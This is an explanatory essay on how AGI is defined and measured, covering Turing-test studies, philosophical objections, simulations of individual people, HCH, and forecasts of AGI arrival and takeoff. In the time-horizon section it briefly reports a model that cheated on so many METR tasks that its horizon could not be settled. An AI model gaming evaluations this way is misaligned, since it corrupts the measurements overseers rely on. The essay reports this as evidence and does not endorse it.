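Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room. The man pretends to be a woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and the interrogator must decide which is which. Then a machine takes the man's place. The machine succeeds if the interrogator decides wrongly as often as before. For example, if men fool interrogators in 40% of games, the machine must also fool them in about 40%. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's famous figures, five minutes of questioning and a 70% chance of correct identification, come from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000.

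Most researchers now use a simpler version in which a person and a machine both claim to be human, and the machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. Jones and Bergen (2026) report the best-known example in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, whose first results came out in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human.

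All the language models received an instruction to convince the interrogator, along with background information such as recent news. Some also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the machine as the human this often:

| Machine | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
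| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | – |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | – |

ELIZA's low score makes it unlikely that results near 50% came from interrogators guessing at random. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human more often than they picked the real people. Jones and Bergen later ran 15-minute games, in which interrogators picked GPT-5 with the persona 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

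Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, kept closer to Turing's rules and got the opposite result. They set no time limit and also ran the man-woman game for comparison. Interrogators were wrong in 21 of the 37 man-woman games, so GPT-4-Turbo needed to fool about 21 interrogators to meet Turing's criterion. It fooled only one in 37 games.

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that models passed earlier tests because the time limits were short. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games count against this, as does Temtsin and colleagues' own finding that a game's length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. Differences in the models and their prompts are likelier explanations. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than Jones and Bergen's GPT-4.5, and their prompt told it to use formal language, whereas Jones and Bergen chose their persona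 after trying five prompts on seven models.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which makes up little of the training data. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role prompt. In 36 games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. That counts as a pass, but the sample is too small to rule out that such judges would pick the human two-thirds of the time. In 23 exchanges, the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but they were right in only two.

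Passing also depends on who is judging. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right about 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical traces of machine-written text, was right 89% of the time. The persona fooled Claude too, cutting its accuracy to 59%, but made little difference to GPTZero.

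Today's models can hold a short conversation that ordinary people can't tell from a human one. This falls far short of general intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same network and knowledge with either prompt, but telling it to act like a shy young person doubled its score. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human, so a very capable machine has to hide some of its ability in order to pass. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, and their results support this. A longer game, with expert interrogators who covered many subjects and set real problems, would be a better proxy for generality.

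### Block's table

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even a perfect performance would not prove intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and sends the next line. Block concluded that this machine had the intelligence of a toaster, even though it conversed as well as its programmers could, because it only looked up its replies.

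Nobody could build this machine. The table needs an entry for every sequence of words the interrogator might have typed so far. Assume there are ten sensible choices for each word, a modest number given Claude Shannon's 1951 estimates of how predictable English is. After ten words the table needs 10^10 entries, which is feasible. After 100 words, or a few minutes of typing, it needs 10^100. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so a table with one entry per atom would cover only one conversation in 10^20.

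Interrogators can also type nonsense. Jones and Bergen allowed 300 characters per message, and there are about 10^429 strings of that length made of letters and spaces. Their interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, so the programmers couldn't safely leave entries for nonsense out of the table. A rule such as "answer gibberish with 'what?'" would replace nearly all of these entries, but a machine that uses such rules is no longer purely a table.

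The size of the table doesn't affect Block's argument, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence is defined as the capacity to converse sensibly, then any possible machine with that capacity must be intelligent, even one too big to fit in the universe. The giant table of AIXI's moves supports a similar objection to Legg and Hutter's measure.

Conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence if a machine could hold one by looking up stored replies. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in 2007 that a machine that passes a long enough test can't be using a lookup table, so it must have a far more compact way of producing its replies. LLaMa-3.1-405B, for example, takes up roughly 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, so it must be generalising from what it has stored. Segersven and Henttonen similarly think that dismissing fluent conversation as mere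 mimicry understates the competence it requires. They are probably right about real machines, but ELIZA is compact too, so compactness alone doesn't show that a machine generalises well.

### Searle's room

John Searle's argument also applies to machines with compact rules. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. He follows the rules to answer written Chinese questions from people outside, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program does nothing more than he does, so Searle concluded that running the program can't be enough for understanding. He held that a simulation of thinking isn't thinking, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

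Functionalists define a mental state by its role. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury typically causes and that makes us wince and want it to stop. On this view, the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, and the man himself no more needs to understand it than a single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. Functionalists reply that his head would then contain a second system that does understand it. They add that some simulations are the real thing, since a simulated calculator really adds. The two sides disagree about whether simulated understanding is real in the same way, or is like simulated rain, which makes nothing wet.

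A functionalist can still agree with Block that a lookup table doesn't think, because nothing in the table plays the role of a belief or a memory. This doesn't require accepting Searle's conclusion about every program.

Neither argument limits what a machine can do, because both philosophers assume that the machine answers perfectly. If Searle's room translates contracts correctly, it could replace a translator whether or not it understands them. Whether it understands might still affect how we ought to treat it.

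### Simulating particular people

Predicting what actual people will do is harder than passing for a person. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) attempted it in *Centaur* by training a Llama model on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They described each experiment in words so that one model could learn from them all. In nearly every experiment, the model predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers gave a familiar experiment a new cover story, changed an experiment's structure or set a new kind of task, such as logic problems.

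Some critics accept Centaur's predictions but deny that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. It argues that Centaur's proponents should defend functionalism instead of assuming it.

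Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues challenged Centaur's predictions. In a memory test, Centaur could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Evidently, a model that matches people across many experiments can still behave very differently from them in a simple one.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated individual people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the study's 2026 revision) each interview and had it answer new questions as the person interviewed. They compared its answers with the person's own on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

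| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always agree with themselves, so researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency. The first version of the study reported a figure of 85% on this measure. The best simulations in the table would get 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer, which requires knowing nothing about the individual, would get 75%. Using that 75% as the starting point is more informative. The best simulations then cover about two-thirds of the distance from there to matching people's own consistency, which is still a good result.

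The improvement disappeared when people played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for simulations based on both interviews and surveys, and 0.28 for a prediction that everyone would make the average choice. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulations' choices were closer than people's to those that would earn the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

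Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got weaker results. They simulated particular people with "digital twins" built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects from luxury goods to online privacy. The twins were 74.8% accurate on average. Twins given only demographic details were 74.6% accurate, a model with no personal information 73.4%, and random answers 62.9%. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20.

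Accuracy here means one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, and it can be high even for a useless twin. If a third of people answer 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, a third answer 4 and a third answer 5, a twin that always answers 4 is off by two-thirds of a point on average. The largest possible error is six points, so the twin is 89% accurate. But it gives the same answer for everybody, so a company couldn't use it to find out which customers would like a product.

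*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with personality questionnaires. Many models made nearly the same predictions for everyone, and their error was low only because most people are near the average. Personal information helped more in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), where models predicted how people would rate messages meant to help them stop smoking. Accuracy rose from about 30% to the low or mid 40s. This accuracy might help in choosing a message, but it is far too low for a digital twin to answer in the person's place.

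The gap between Park and Peng's results is probably partly due to how new the questions were. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interviews, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng's twins were tested on new topics, where knowing someone's past answers helped much less. Tests on new topics are more relevant to general intelligence, since a worker has to deal with situations that no interview covered.

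### A person who can consult copies

Even a simulation that was faithful for only an hour at a time might be very useful if many copies could work together. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described an idealised version called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has a limited time to answer a question and can pass sub-questions to copies of themselves. Each copy has the same amount of time and can consult further copies. Christiano proposed HCH as a target for training AI, which would learn to give the answers that the whole tree of copies would give.

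Suppose the question is whether a town should replace its 2,000 street lamps with LEDs. The tree might look like this:

- What would the new lamps cost? At $300 each, $600,000.
- How much would they save each year? This copy asks two more:
  - How much electricity would one lamp save? 100 watts for 4,000 hours, or 400 kilowatt-hours.
  - What does the town pay for electricity? 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.
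  - It then works out that 2,000 lamps would save $120,000 a year.
- How long do the new lamps last? About 15 years.

The person at the top sees that the lamps would pay for themselves in five years and recommends buying them. The tree has six people, including the one at the top, and nobody needs more than a few minutes. If everyone asked ten sub-questions and the tree went six levels down, it would contain over a million people.

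But no one in this tree asks whether residents would mind the harsher light. The copy who looks up the electricity price doesn't know what the price is for. The person at the top could ask a copy "What have I left out?" That would probably work for street lamps, but it would work less well for a scientific problem where nobody yet knows what matters.

HCH can approach general intelligence only if people can split hard problems into pieces that a person can handle briefly, while keeping the tree to a reasonable size. If size didn't matter, any problem that a computer can solve could be split this way. Each copy would carry out one step of a program by reading a few symbols, applying a rule and passing on the result. The copies would be following rules like the man in Searle's room, and the ability would come from the program, which somebody would first have to find. The tree could also search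 through every possible answer, but it would quickly become as impractical as Block's table.

There is a lot of everyday evidence that large tasks can be split up, since companies and scientific fields divide enormous projects among many people. But those people work for years, while each copy in HCH works for an hour. A physicist who has spent a decade on a problem has hunches she couldn't fully write down, and a fresh copy would have to start from whatever notes the last one left. Defenders of HCH can reply that the tree of copies could also split up the work of building an intuition, by trying many small cases and summarising them, though nobody has shown that this works for research.

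Ought, a non-profit laboratory co-founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, tested the premise under the name "factored cognition". In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), its researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument but not the review or the other steps. The participants exposed some of the false claims by noticing an implausible step, but they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, which made the method unreliable even for arguments of a few steps. Judging the steps was also easier than dividing up the arguments, which someone else had already done.

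Ought later replaced the people with language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) examined where a model went wrong on questions about scientific papers and split the steps that caused errors into smaller ones. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. But people designed the splits after studying the failures, and the answers were already in the papers. The experiments support decomposition for checking and for finding information much more than for discovering something new.

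### Whether imitation caps ability

A model that predicted human writing perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes along with their insights. If it were asked to prove a theorem that no one can prove, it should write the kind of failed proof a person would write, because that is the most likely continuation. Its training would not reward it for doing better than the people it learned from.

One reply is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). A writer can multiply two large prime numbers and put down the product followed by the primes, but a model would have to factorise the product to predict the primes. Similarly, a chemist reports the result of an experiment after seeing it, while a model has to predict it. Perfect prediction would therefore require superhuman ability,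 but a real model might never learn to do it and remain uncertain instead.

Imitation can also cancel out individual errors. In a chess position, for example, 40% of weak players might find the best move while the rest split evenly among six others. A model that copies these proportions plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. Edwin Zhang and colleagues used this effect in *Transcendence* (2024), where a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500. This method fails when most people make the same mistake.

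Even an exact imitation of a person could do more than the person if it ran faster, never tired and worked alongside thousands of copies of itself. HCH relies on this kind of advantage, so it also depends on how well the work can be divided among the copies.

The mathematical results of 2026 refute a strong version of the cap by showing that a system that starts by learning from human text can go beyond what any human has written. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The Lean community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), using a language in which a computer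 checks every step. Mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades without settling them.

A defender of the cap could point out that these systems do more than imitate. After learning to predict text, leading models go through reinforcement learning, in which they try problems and receive a reward for success. Mathematics suits this training because a computer can check the answers. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in words Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The results therefore don't show how far imitation alone could go, but that matters little for predicting AI's abilities, since developers have no reason to stop at imitation.

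Models may remain limited for longer in work that only people can judge, such as choosing a worthwhile research question. Epoch's tests of models on its own work suggest that they are still weak at this. A model rewarded according to people's ratings can learn to produce whatever people recognise as good, but it isn't rewarded for improvements they can't see. It could still exceed them, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced.

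## How the choice of target changes forecasts of arrival and takeoff

The choice of criterion for AGI can move a forecast of its arrival by decades. Part of that shift reflects real differences between the targets, but a 2023 survey of AI researchers showed that a surprising amount comes from wording.

### Seventy years between two questions

That autumn AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them, chosen at random, about high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, and others about full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour. In a similar survey a year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164.

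Some people gave the probability that the milestone would arrive within a fixed number of years. Others named the years by which it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50%. People who answer in the first format tend to give later dates than people who answer in the second, even for the same milestone. The curve fitting also makes the 2116 date unreliable, because nobody in the first group gave a probability for a year more than about half a century away. Their contribution to that date therefore depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

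AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups can't plausibly explain a gap of 69 years, but the preceding questions might. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for four particular ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Respondents who were asked about tasks got no such reminder of the hard cases. The word "occupation" may also bring to mind responsibility, licences and customers who prefer a human, although AI Impacts told respondents to set adoption aside, while "task" may suggest something short and well defined.

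It is also possible that few people think through what "every task" covers. The same survey asked about 39 specific tasks, and the median for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 27 years away. That is 2050, three years after machines were supposed to be able to do everything. (The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, and the Lean community certified the proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, about three years after the survey.)

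AI Impacts changed the wording and the preceding questions together, so its data can't separate these explanations. Asking the same people both questions and having them reconcile their answers would help. For now, the survey is better evidence of how unstable the forecast dates are than of when either milestone will arrive.

### Who decides that it has happened

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI is compared with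 human performance in 2025, and may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. An ordinary median is the year by which the overall chance reaches 50%, which here means the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). The experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their ordinary median would fall somewhere around 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats medians of several answers as if one person had given them all.

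The institute's AGI is in most respects easier to achieve than high-level machine intelligence. The machine doesn't have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and can cost more than a person. It is harder in one respect, since the machine has to beat someone near the top of each profession. On balance, one would expect a date earlier than 2047, particularly after three more years of rapid progress, but the experts gave a later one. The people and the questions both changed between the surveys, so we can't tell whether this reflects real pessimism. The standard also varies slightly within the institute's post, where a footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance", which is stricter than the 90th percentile.

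Forecasts also depend on who decides whether the milestone has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's question resolves when more than half of its panel agree that AGI exists, so panellists are forecasting the panel's opinion rather than the event itself. The institute had to revise an earlier report after confusing the two. It had asked what share of the panel would pick each of three scenarios as the best description of progress by 2030, and had presented the answers as probabilities. If everybody were certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, their forecast for "rapid" should be 25%, even though they think rapid progress has no chance. The AGI question is less affected because it requires a majority, but the date would still be later if the panel were slow to agree.

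Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, relies on checklists instead. Its main AGI question resolves when a single system can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio
- assemble a complicated model car from the instructions
- average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt

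A separate question on "weakly general" AI has easier requirements, including a maths exam for American school-leavers, the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge, and a Turing test of the kind run for the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019.

A checklist leaves less room for argument than a panel does, but a question with four conditions resolves only when all four are met. An AI that did every office job but couldn't assemble the car would leave the question open. Language models have been good at exams and programming problems for some time, so a forecast on the main question is largely a forecast about robot dexterity and about whether anyone will run all four tests on one machine.

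### What one trend implies for different targets

The following is arithmetic and not a forecast. It takes METR's latest trend and asks how much the answer changes when only the target does. Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% time horizon at up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, the wait for a longer horizon would be

months = 3.6 × log₂(target in hours ÷ 27)

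A work-year is about 2,000 hours, and a work-month is a twelfth of that, or 167 hours. A work-month is 6.2 times the present horizon, so reaching it takes 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months. A work-year is 74 times the present horizon, so reaching it takes 6.2 doublings, or 22 months.

The forecast date moves later if the AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. METR's data file, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces, gives an early version of Claude Mythos a horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%. The ratio is 5.6, so meeting the stricter standard takes another 2.5 doublings, or nine months. METR found that the two trends rise at a very similar rate, so the delay should be about the same for tasks of any length.

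| Target | At 50% success | At 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| One work-year | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 31 months (mid-2029) |

Changing the target from month-long to year-long tasks adds 13 months to the forecast, and raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% adds nine. The second delay could be anywhere from seven and a half months to a year, because the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons ranges from about four to ten among the six recent models that Metavert lists. Extending GPT-5's curve in the same way to 99% success gives a delay of about 29 months, though nobody has measured a horizon at that level.

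Errors in the length of the tasks have a limited effect on the forecast dates, because the horizons double so quickly. ErnestScribbler considered a 2.3-fold error in the horizons, which would shift the dates by only about four months. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47% and bring each date forward by one or two months. The human times for long tasks still need checking, because when METR (2026) enlarged its older set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

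A different doubling time has a much larger effect. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was about seven months. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of one work-year in 43 months instead of 22. How cheating is scored can matter as much. METR couldn't settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on so many tasks. According to Metavert, the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that difference shifts the forecast by more than 16 months.

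Fithian found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. This anomaly appears in tasks shorter than 30 minutes, so it matters less here. But his data include no tasks close to a work-year long, so this part of the line is untested.

The most serious objection is that the tests may use the wrong tasks. Naam found a 33- to 41-fold gap between METR-style horizons and those inside OpenAI and Google. If that gap held steady, AI would reach each horizon in real research about a year and a half after reaching it on the tests. But he thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If he is right, adding a fixed delay to the forecasts would not be enough.

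The institute's panel also forecast METR's numbers, and was too cautious. In the spring, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published Mythos's 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The median expert expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. On METR's trend, today's 80% horizon of nearly five hours would reach eight in under three months. METR's newer tasks are harder than the ones the panel had in mind, so if anything this comparison understates the difference. The panel's caution here gives some reason to suspect that its AGI dates are also too late. But a panellist who was wrong about software tests could still be right that they reveal little about other work, such as a head teacher's.

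### Three definitions of takeoff

Takeoff forecasts depend on a starting point as well as an end point. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the transition from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. He called it fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries.

Paul Christiano proposed an economic definition in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's highest past growth rate, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would feel extremely fast to anyone living through it. The whole process could take less than a decade, which Bostrom would call moderate. Christiano was asking whether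 the world would get a period of obvious, drastic change before the most extreme change. His definition doesn't mention human-level AI, so people can use it without agreeing on what human-level AI is.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point where it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI that the work requires. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. With a 5% threshold, one or two successes such as self-driving vehicles could count as the start of takeoff, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

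Two imaginary histories show how far these definitions can disagree.

In the first, AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2027 and improves gradually until it reaches human level, or 100%, on 1 March 2035. Superintelligence follows on 10 March. World output doubles between 2031 and 2035 as firms adopt partial automation, and doubles again during 2036.

In the second, AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks during 2028, and then improves so slowly that superintelligence takes until 2050. Firms could profit from reorganising around AI but put it off, and the economy grows at 3% a year. In 2040 competition forces them all to reorganise at once, and output doubles within the year.

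| Definition | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Nine days: fast | 21 years: slow |
| Christiano | Four-year doubling comes first: slow | One-year doubling comes first: fast |
| Davidson | About eight years: slow by his estimates | One year: fast |

Every verdict in the first column is reversed in the second. Christiano's verdict also depends on how firms reorganise. If firms in the second history had reorganised steadily through the 2030s, then with the same AI the economy could have doubled over four years before it first doubled in one, and the takeoff would have counted as slow.

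### Davidson's model

Davidson's model treats takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than one that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten, though he finds anything from one factor of ten to eight plausible. The speed is how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run grows, which depends on three quantities that multiply together:

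effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

So if algorithms become twice as efficient, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing and spending triples, effective compute grows ninefold.

Davidson expected effective compute to grow about threefold a year with human effort alone, so the gap would take eight years to cross. The full model changes this estimate in several steps.

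| Step | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 years |
| Add bottlenecks and other complications to human investment | 12 years |
| Let AI automate part of the research and the economy | 5 years |
| Allow for uncertainty about the inputs | 4 years |
| Allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

The third row adds feedback. AI that can do some of the work of designing algorithms and chips speeds up progress in both, which produces AI that can do more of that work. In the fourth row, the typical gap between today's models and AGI is smaller because it rules out combinations of training difficulty and gap size that can't both hold. If AGI turns out to be fairly easy to train, for example, the gap can't be a factor of a million.

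The simulations gave a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve and a half years. After adjusting by eye for things the model omits, Davidson kept the median at three years and widened the range. He also expected the step from AGI to superintelligence, which is all of what Bostrom calls takeoff, to take less than a year.

Takeoff is longer when it is measured only on tasks in software and hardware research. The median time from 20% to 100% automation is 4.3 years for those tasks, compared with 2.9 years for the economy as a whole. Research tasks are easier to automate in the model, so AI reaches 20% of them earlier, when progress is still slow.

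The inputs to Davidson's model need updating. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, which they call conservative. At that rate, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take four years even without acceleration from AI, half as long as in Davidson's simple version. His assumption that AI's abilities improve smoothly with effective compute is harder to check. He also leaves out training data and most of the delays between building an AI and using it, and he assumes that present methods will lead to AGI if developers scale them up enough. These assumptions mostly favour a fast takeoff, though a sudden discovery would make takeoff faster than the model predicts.

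Davidson's model also gave an earlier arrival date for AGI, with a median of 2043 compared with the 2053 he quotes for Cotra's biological anchors, even though he used the same estimates of how much computing AGI would need. Most of the difference comes from higher spending and from AI speeding up its own development.

### Forecasting the automation of AI research

Some forecasters now put their effort into narrower milestones that would come before AGI, or at least before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts these three:

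- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

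The AI Futures Project first forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In its August 2026 update, the group calls this method weak because nobody knows how long a horizon the Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now prefers to start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help.

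Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was about 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. Naming an exact milestone gave the forecasters a number they could argue about, but the date is still uncertain because it is sensitive to the starting value. An internal survey at Anthropic suggested an uplift of 4, and the group derived a doubling time of three and a half months from such surveys. Those inputs would shorten the wait to nine months. With an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and his five-month doubling time, the wait would be 44 months.

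The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved a lot in a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That median changed little in August. In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

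The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November.

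Lifland and colleagues made simple extrapolations of recent trends, which gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their model that matched the observed 1.7, and these had a median of February 2027. The second method deserves less trust. If an observation was very unlikely under a model, the few runs that fit it may fit for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues say they looked for what had gone wrong in the model and reached no strong conclusions.

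Outsiders can't check the key input either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR is independent of Anthropic and was free to publish its overall conclusions, so the estimate still has some value as evidence. But a forecast for next year that rests mainly on one uncertain number from one company could easily move back again.

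The group's definition of takeoff differs from the three above. *AI 2027* depicted a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that actual progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, at which the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August the estimate was 70–90%. A takeoff that starts with automated coding includes part of Davidson's takeoff and all of Bostrom's, so a forecaster who expects it to take 18 months may agree entirely with one who expects Bostrom's to take six months.

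### AGI or narrower milestones

The best argument for dropping AGI as a marker is that it combines questions with different answers. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of when AI will fully automate AI research from the question of whether progress would keep accelerating after that. METR's findings moved him strongly towards an earlier date for full automation but only moderately towards an acceleration that leads to superintelligence, a difference that a single "AGI date" could not have captured. He reasons that AI is evidently adding a lot of research labour, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back progress later.

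Narrower milestones can also come early enough to be useful. If automated research is what speeds everything up, a government that waits for AI to match people at every office job will react late. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could bring a series of transformations rather than one big change, in which case the arrival of human-level AGI would be one date among many. Cotra's milestone of a self-sufficient AI population is also appealing because it is tied to a particular danger, though it would come much later.

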